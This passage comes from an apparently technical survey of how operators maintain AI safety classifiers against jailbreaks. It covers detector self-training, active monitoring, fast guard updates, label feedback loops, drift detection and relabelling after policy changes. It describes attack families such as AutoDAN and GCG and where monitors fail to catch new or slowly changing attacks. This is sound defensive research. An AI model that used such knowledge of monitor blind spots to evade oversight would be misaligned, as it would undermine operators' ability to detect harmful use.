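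Piet and colleagues attribute the success in the first row to how slowly these jailbreaks changed. The dataset also made the task easier. Its 3,000 JailbreakChat items combine only 76 distinct jailbreaks with different harmful requests, so a jailbreak the detector had learned would appear again many times. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't adapt to the detector.

A bigger worry is that the detector's "jailbreak" labels would be less reliable if jailbreaks were rarer than in the dataset, where they make up 17% of examples. At that rate, with a 0.3% miss rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 99.5% of those labels would be right. In a million messages of which 0.1% are jailbreaks, the same detector would catch 997 jailbreaks but also flag 999 harmless messages. About half of the "jailbreak" examples in its next training set would then be wrong. The study doesn't test self-training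 with jailbreaks that rare.

### Finding attacks that the detector has never seen

Self-training can't be expected to find an attack that the current detector labels harmless. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, that tests what a prompt does:

1. It looks for prompts that got a harmful answer, according to OpenAI's moderation model.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
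3. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a model.
4. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that got harmful answers, fewer than the self-trained detector caught. But it did much better on two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. Among prompts that got harmful answers, it caught 51% of AutoDAN attacks and 79% of GCG attacks, while the detector caught 10% and 14%. The 2,800 prompts used only 32 AutoDAN suffixes and 24 GCG suffixes, so these rates are less certain than they would be with 2,800 independent attacks.

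On the main dataset, using both systems together lowered the miss rate from 0.2% to 0.1% but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1%. Piet and colleagues think active monitoring may be better for showing analysts possible new attacks than for labelling training data automatically.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares a model's internal activity on the last ten prompts with its activity on each known kind of attack. If the closest known attack is a poor match three times in a row, the method raises an alarm and sends all later prompts for stricter review. It detected 46% of unseen attack sources. A version that uses the whole prompt history detected 65%, but an earlier attack can affect its results for longer.

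Adding either version to an existing guard raised the share of otherwise successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. The method assumes a stream of attack prompts, so these results don't show how often it would raise an alarm in ordinary traffic. It may be more useful for watching an account the operator already suspects.

### Updating a guard from a few examples

Once people find a new attack, they need to train the guard on it quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) showed that fine-tuning a guard on a few examples of attacks could substantially reduce the success of both those attacks and new variants, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. Generating many more variants from the examples was important to the result.

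*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a production version of this idea at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 harmful and harmless training items, and other automated checks remove bad ones. The system then favours items that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and trains a new guard on them and on data kept from earlier rounds.

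An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Those figures don't include the time before anyone notices the threat. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and people took over.

Before the updates, the guard caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling, but it flagged 67% of the harmless prompts in a role-play set. Lowering the threshold in response to every new threat would have made the role-play problem worse. After the updates, the false-alarm rates on the two test sets were 1.5% and 1.7%.

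Sangfor releases an updated guard automatically if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one. The second condition compares the guard only with the previous version, so a guard that lost four points on an old threat in each of five updates would meet that condition every time and end up 20 points worse. This didn't happen in the published results, where the F1 score on the first threat was 96.7% after the first update and 96.2% after the sixth. Comparing each update with an older baseline as well would still be safer.

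Retesting old attacks matters because an update can sharply reduce how many of them a classifier catches. When *Beyond AUROC* added SAA-style reference examples to MTK on Mistral, average recall fell from 47.2% to 9.5% on the other 11 attack families, and from 43.8% to 32.4% on SAA itself. Mo and colleagues try to avoid this by training a separate guard for each new threat and leaving the old ones unchanged. The component that routes messages to the guards still has to change, so it needs retesting.

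Other recent systems update themselves more continuously. *DARWIN* (2026) trains its guard on attacks from a generator that keeps developing new ones, and reports 95.0% average recall on nine benchmarks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95.8%, which, unlike recall, accounts for false alarms. It also finds that both outside information and feedback from the system's own operation improve detection.

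### Why blocked traffic gives poor feedback

When a guard blocks a prompt, the model never answers it, so the operator can't see whether the answer would have been harmful. If the block was a mistake, the only sign of it may be that the user is annoyed.

Retraining a guard on its own verdicts can make its mistakes permanent. Suppose nurses ask 2,000 questions about dangerous doses each week, and the guard wrongly blocks 400 of them. If the operator adds those 400 to the training data as harmful, the next version may block 600. Measured against its own labels, the original guard would appear to have made no mistakes.

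Random label errors are less dangerous than consistent ones because they don't all train the classifier toward the same wrong rule. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a small guard model stayed accurate when a large fraction of its training labels were randomly corrupted. This doesn't show that a guard would tolerate the errors in the nurses' questions, which all have the same wrong label.

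The main remedy is for people to label random samples of blocked and passed messages without seeing the classifier's decision. They can also run a blocked prompt on an isolated copy of the model and read the answer, much as Anthropic replayed its bounty queries on an unprotected model. The operator should keep some of these human labels out of training so that it always has an independent test.

It also helps to keep two gold sets, a fixed one with the same items every time and a refreshed one with newly labelled items from recent traffic. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) similarly recommends moving from fixed benchmarks to continuous data collection, because content, policies and labels all change.

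| Errors on the fixed set | Errors on the refreshed set | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Higher | Traffic or attacks changed |
| Higher | Higher | The classifier or its prompt changed |
| Lower | Unchanged or higher | Developers tuned the classifier to the fixed set |

These comparisons need enough harmful examples. If each refreshed set has only 100, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% is about two standard errors, so an operator could easily overlook real drift or mistake chance variation for it.

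Appeals add evidence about false alarms, but only from people who know about a block and care enough to object. Suppose a service blocks 10,000 messages, users appeal 200 of the blocks and reviewers reverse 120. The reversal rate is 60%, but the appeals confirm mistakes in only 1.2% of all blocks. The true share of mistaken blocks could be much higher, and estimating it requires reviewing a random sample of blocks.

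### What can an operator monitor without labels?

Human labels arrive slowly, so operators also watch the classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method detected 86.8% of artificial changes, after an average of about 40 messages. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the alarm threshold.

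The changes tested were drastic, with traffic going from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. If harm rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the cumulative distribution of scores can move by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a standard test needs about 1.8 million scores to detect a gap that small. At a million messages a day, the daily flag count would rise by 890, while chance alone typically moves it by about 100, so it would reveal the change sooner. An operator should therefore watch the flag rate and the number of very high scores as well as the whole distribution.

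Operators need to count missing scores separately, because the average score could look steady even when the monitor returns no valid scores. Leong found that some reasoning models used up their token limit before giving a verdict, and the software recorded a default score instead. With a limit of 16 tokens, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each.

Average confidence can't safely replace labels for checking whether a classifier still works. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a toxicity classifier that reads embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Noise was added to the embeddings to imitate an update to the language model. The classifier's performance fell to chance, but its average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%.

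Their formula adds random noise to each of 896 coordinates, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees in total. They describe the shift as about one degree, which would make the result alarming. They also didn't test a real model update. The study therefore doesn't show that ordinary updates break classifiers, but it does show that confidence can stay high after a classifier has stopped working. Their advice to run a labelled test at every model update is sensible and takes little effort to follow.

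### Relabelling after a policy change

Piet and colleagues assumed that a prompt's correct label never changes. This is reasonable for studying attacks, but it doesn't hold when a policy change makes a previously correct label wrong. For example, when OpenAI loosened its criterion for referring accounts to the police, some earlier decisions not to refer were no longer correct examples under the new policy.

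In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu for hostility between men and women, using four levels of risk. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, so a classifier that perfectly followed the old policy would be right on only 80% of the 50,000 posts under the new one.

An operator who doesn't relabel the gold set after a policy change may reject a good update. Suppose a set has 100 harmful items, and a new policy allows ten of them but forbids 20 others. A classifier that follows the new policy perfectly would flag 110 items, but only 90 of them are harmful under the old labels. Its measured recall would be 90% and its precision 82%, while a classifier that still followed the old policy perfectly would get 100% on both.

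Teams could reasonably record which rule decided each label. When a rule changes, reviewers can then relabel every item decided under it, plus a random sample of the others in case the change had wider effects than expected. They also need to add new borderline cases, because an old gold set may contain very few examples of content the policy used to ignore. The labelled items used to set thresholds need the same updates.

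Lu and colleagues' system makes policy changes easier by keeping labels outside the model. For each new post, it finds the 16 most similar of 40,000 stored examples. Each one that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label, and if none are, the post goes to a person. After a policy change, the operator updates the stored labels and, if necessary, the similarity thresholds, without retraining the model. Relabelling still takes work, but the operator would need many of those labels anyway to test a retrained classifier.

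*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a small system that predicts when the classifier's verdict conflicts with the operator's policy. In tests on three classifiers and two datasets, the added system caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. It also repaired most of the drift episodes in the study without retraining the classifier.

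### An upkeep routine

No source describes a complete routine, but several describe parts of one. The intervals below are reasoned advice, and a service under heavy attack would need shorter ones.

| When | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Check flag rates by category, score distributions and missing scores | Leong tested score monitoring and found the missing-score problem; the rest is reasoned advice |
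| Weekly | Label random samples of flagged and passed messages, and review appeals | Reasoned advice |
| Monthly | Run the fixed and refreshed gold sets | Dobi and colleagues describe refreshed sets for detecting drift at Pinterest; adding a fixed one is reasoned advice |
| New model or classifier | Run a labelled test and recheck every threshold before release | Sahoo and colleagues recommend labelled tests at model updates |
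| New attack family | Collect examples, update the guard and retest old attacks | Sangfor's practice |
| Incident | Replay the case and add it to the tests | OpenAI built tests from its agents' failures |
| New policy | Relabel the gold set and reset the thresholds | Lu and colleagues relabel stored cases and recalibrate thresholds |

Before switching to a new classifier or threshold, the operator should run it in shadow mode on live traffic, as Anthropic did for a month with its production classifiers. Reviewers can then concentrate on the messages where the old and new versions disagree. Suppose the results for one day are:

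| Flagged by | Messages | Harmful share in a random sample | Estimated harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 1,090 | 2% | 22 |
| New version only | 700 | 20% | 140 |

The new version catches about 118 more harmful messages and raises about 508 fewer false alarms. Reviewers didn't have to read messages that both versions flagged or both passed, because those don't affect either difference. Reviewers would still need to sample those messages to estimate either version's miss rate.

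The comparison is simpler if only the threshold changes. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 newly flags only the messages that score at least 0.8 but less than 0.9, so reviewers can sample just those. Shadow mode can't show how attackers will respond to the new version, because they are still reacting to the old one. The operator should therefore watch the new version closely after the switch and keep the old one ready to restore.

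Every published or internal figure should come with a record of the classifier version, its prompt, the threshold, the policy version, and the test items' sources, dates, and sampling and labelling methods. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation benchmark, promises similar records with each release, including label definitions, prompt templates and any changes to the annotations. Operators should also keep the raw scores and the counts behind each percentage so they can recalculate old results at a new threshold.

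Some changes make old and new figures impossible to compare directly. For example, OpenAI's fixes to its simulation prevented a fair check of the GPT-5.5 forecasts. The best solution is to use both the old and new methods on the same items for at least one round. If the miss rate on those items is 8% under the old policy's labels and 12% under the new ones, the four-point difference comes from the policy change, not from a worse classifier.
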